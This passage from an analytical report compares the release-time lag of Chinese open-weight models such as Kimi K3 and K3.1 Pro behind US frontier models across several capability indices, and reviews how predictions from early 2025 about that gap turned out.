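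In *Import AI 465*, Clark quotes Moonshot as writing that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, also thought the model showed signs of tuning to benchmarks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested image understanding or work as an agent, and none tested long texts, hacking or advanced mathematics.

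scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag on two scales. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index it was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On the ECI it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. scaling01 used a preliminary score, but the later one in Epoch AI's data falls between the same two models. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 was strong. It was much weaker in research-level mathematics, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

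The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it covers more subjects and accounts for their difficulty. By the same method, R1's lag was between 1.1 and 4.3 months. Kimi K3, which supposedly erased the US lead, was therefore at least as far behind at release as R1 had been.

Raschka puts Kimi K3's lag at 95 days. That matches the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April to 27 July, when Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. Customers could already use the model on 16 July, and counting to that date gives a lag of 84 days. For open-weight models, counting to the first public access instead of the publication of the weights can change the lag by a week or two.

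The most recent measurement is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. On this index, the lag at release has fallen from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ECI gives a longer lag for Kimi K3 and probably a shorter one for R1, so it does not support such a steady decline.

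All these figures leave out models that companies use internally or give to only a few customers. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its own employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. The first generally available model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. Counting from 24 February instead would add about two months to the time a Chinese developer needs to reach the same level. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know less about them.

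scaling01 also made a forecast, that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. That now looks too slow. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher in November than Fable 5, a model slightly above the estimate for Mythos Preview on the ECI. If the two scales agree on this, China took about seven months.

### How the predictions of early 2025 turned out

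Amodei had predicted that the quick catch-up on reasoning models would not last once companies spent more on reinforcement learning. He was right about 2025, because R1 passed o1-mini after about four months, but Chinese developers then needed seven months to match o1 and more than nine to match o3. He was wrong if he meant that only a few very rich companies would stay competitive. By the middle of 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had models within about six points of one another on the ECI, and the best of them was about five months behind US models.

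Patel and colleagues had predicted more generally that followers would take longer to match new capabilities. Patel later helped write *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which reports the opposite. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. It finds that the time open-weight models took to catch up with the first closed model halved from each era to the next. The article attributes this to a cycle in which one company finds a new method, moves ahead, and loses its advantage once others have worked out what it did.

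This result is compatible with the ECI data because the two measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first model of an era, while the leading company is already improving on that model. R1 quickly overtook the first reasoning models, but it had not caught up with o1, let alone o3. A follower can take less time to copy each new method and still remain half a year behind the best model.

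Amodei predicted that the lag would grow, as did Patel and colleagues, and it did for about a year. OpenAI's claim in March 2025 that the lead was narrowing was wrong for the rest of that year and right only for the first half of 2026. Assuming a constant lag of six or seven months would have been more accurate than either view. Every lag in the table of US records falls within the three to ten months that people had estimated in early 2025.

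The lag could grow again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that export controls and US action against distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be about as long as the lag for o3.

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 has been American, so the two countries have not converged on the tie that Marcus expected. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had equalled GPT-5.4 Pro by August 2026, five months after its release. Marcus was closer with his claim that rivals would soon match GPT-5, whichever company built it. Google passed it in little more than three months, but a Chinese company needed eight. He also said that technical leads would last months or even weeks, and months was right for the US lead over China. Individual US companies often lost the record to one another sooner.
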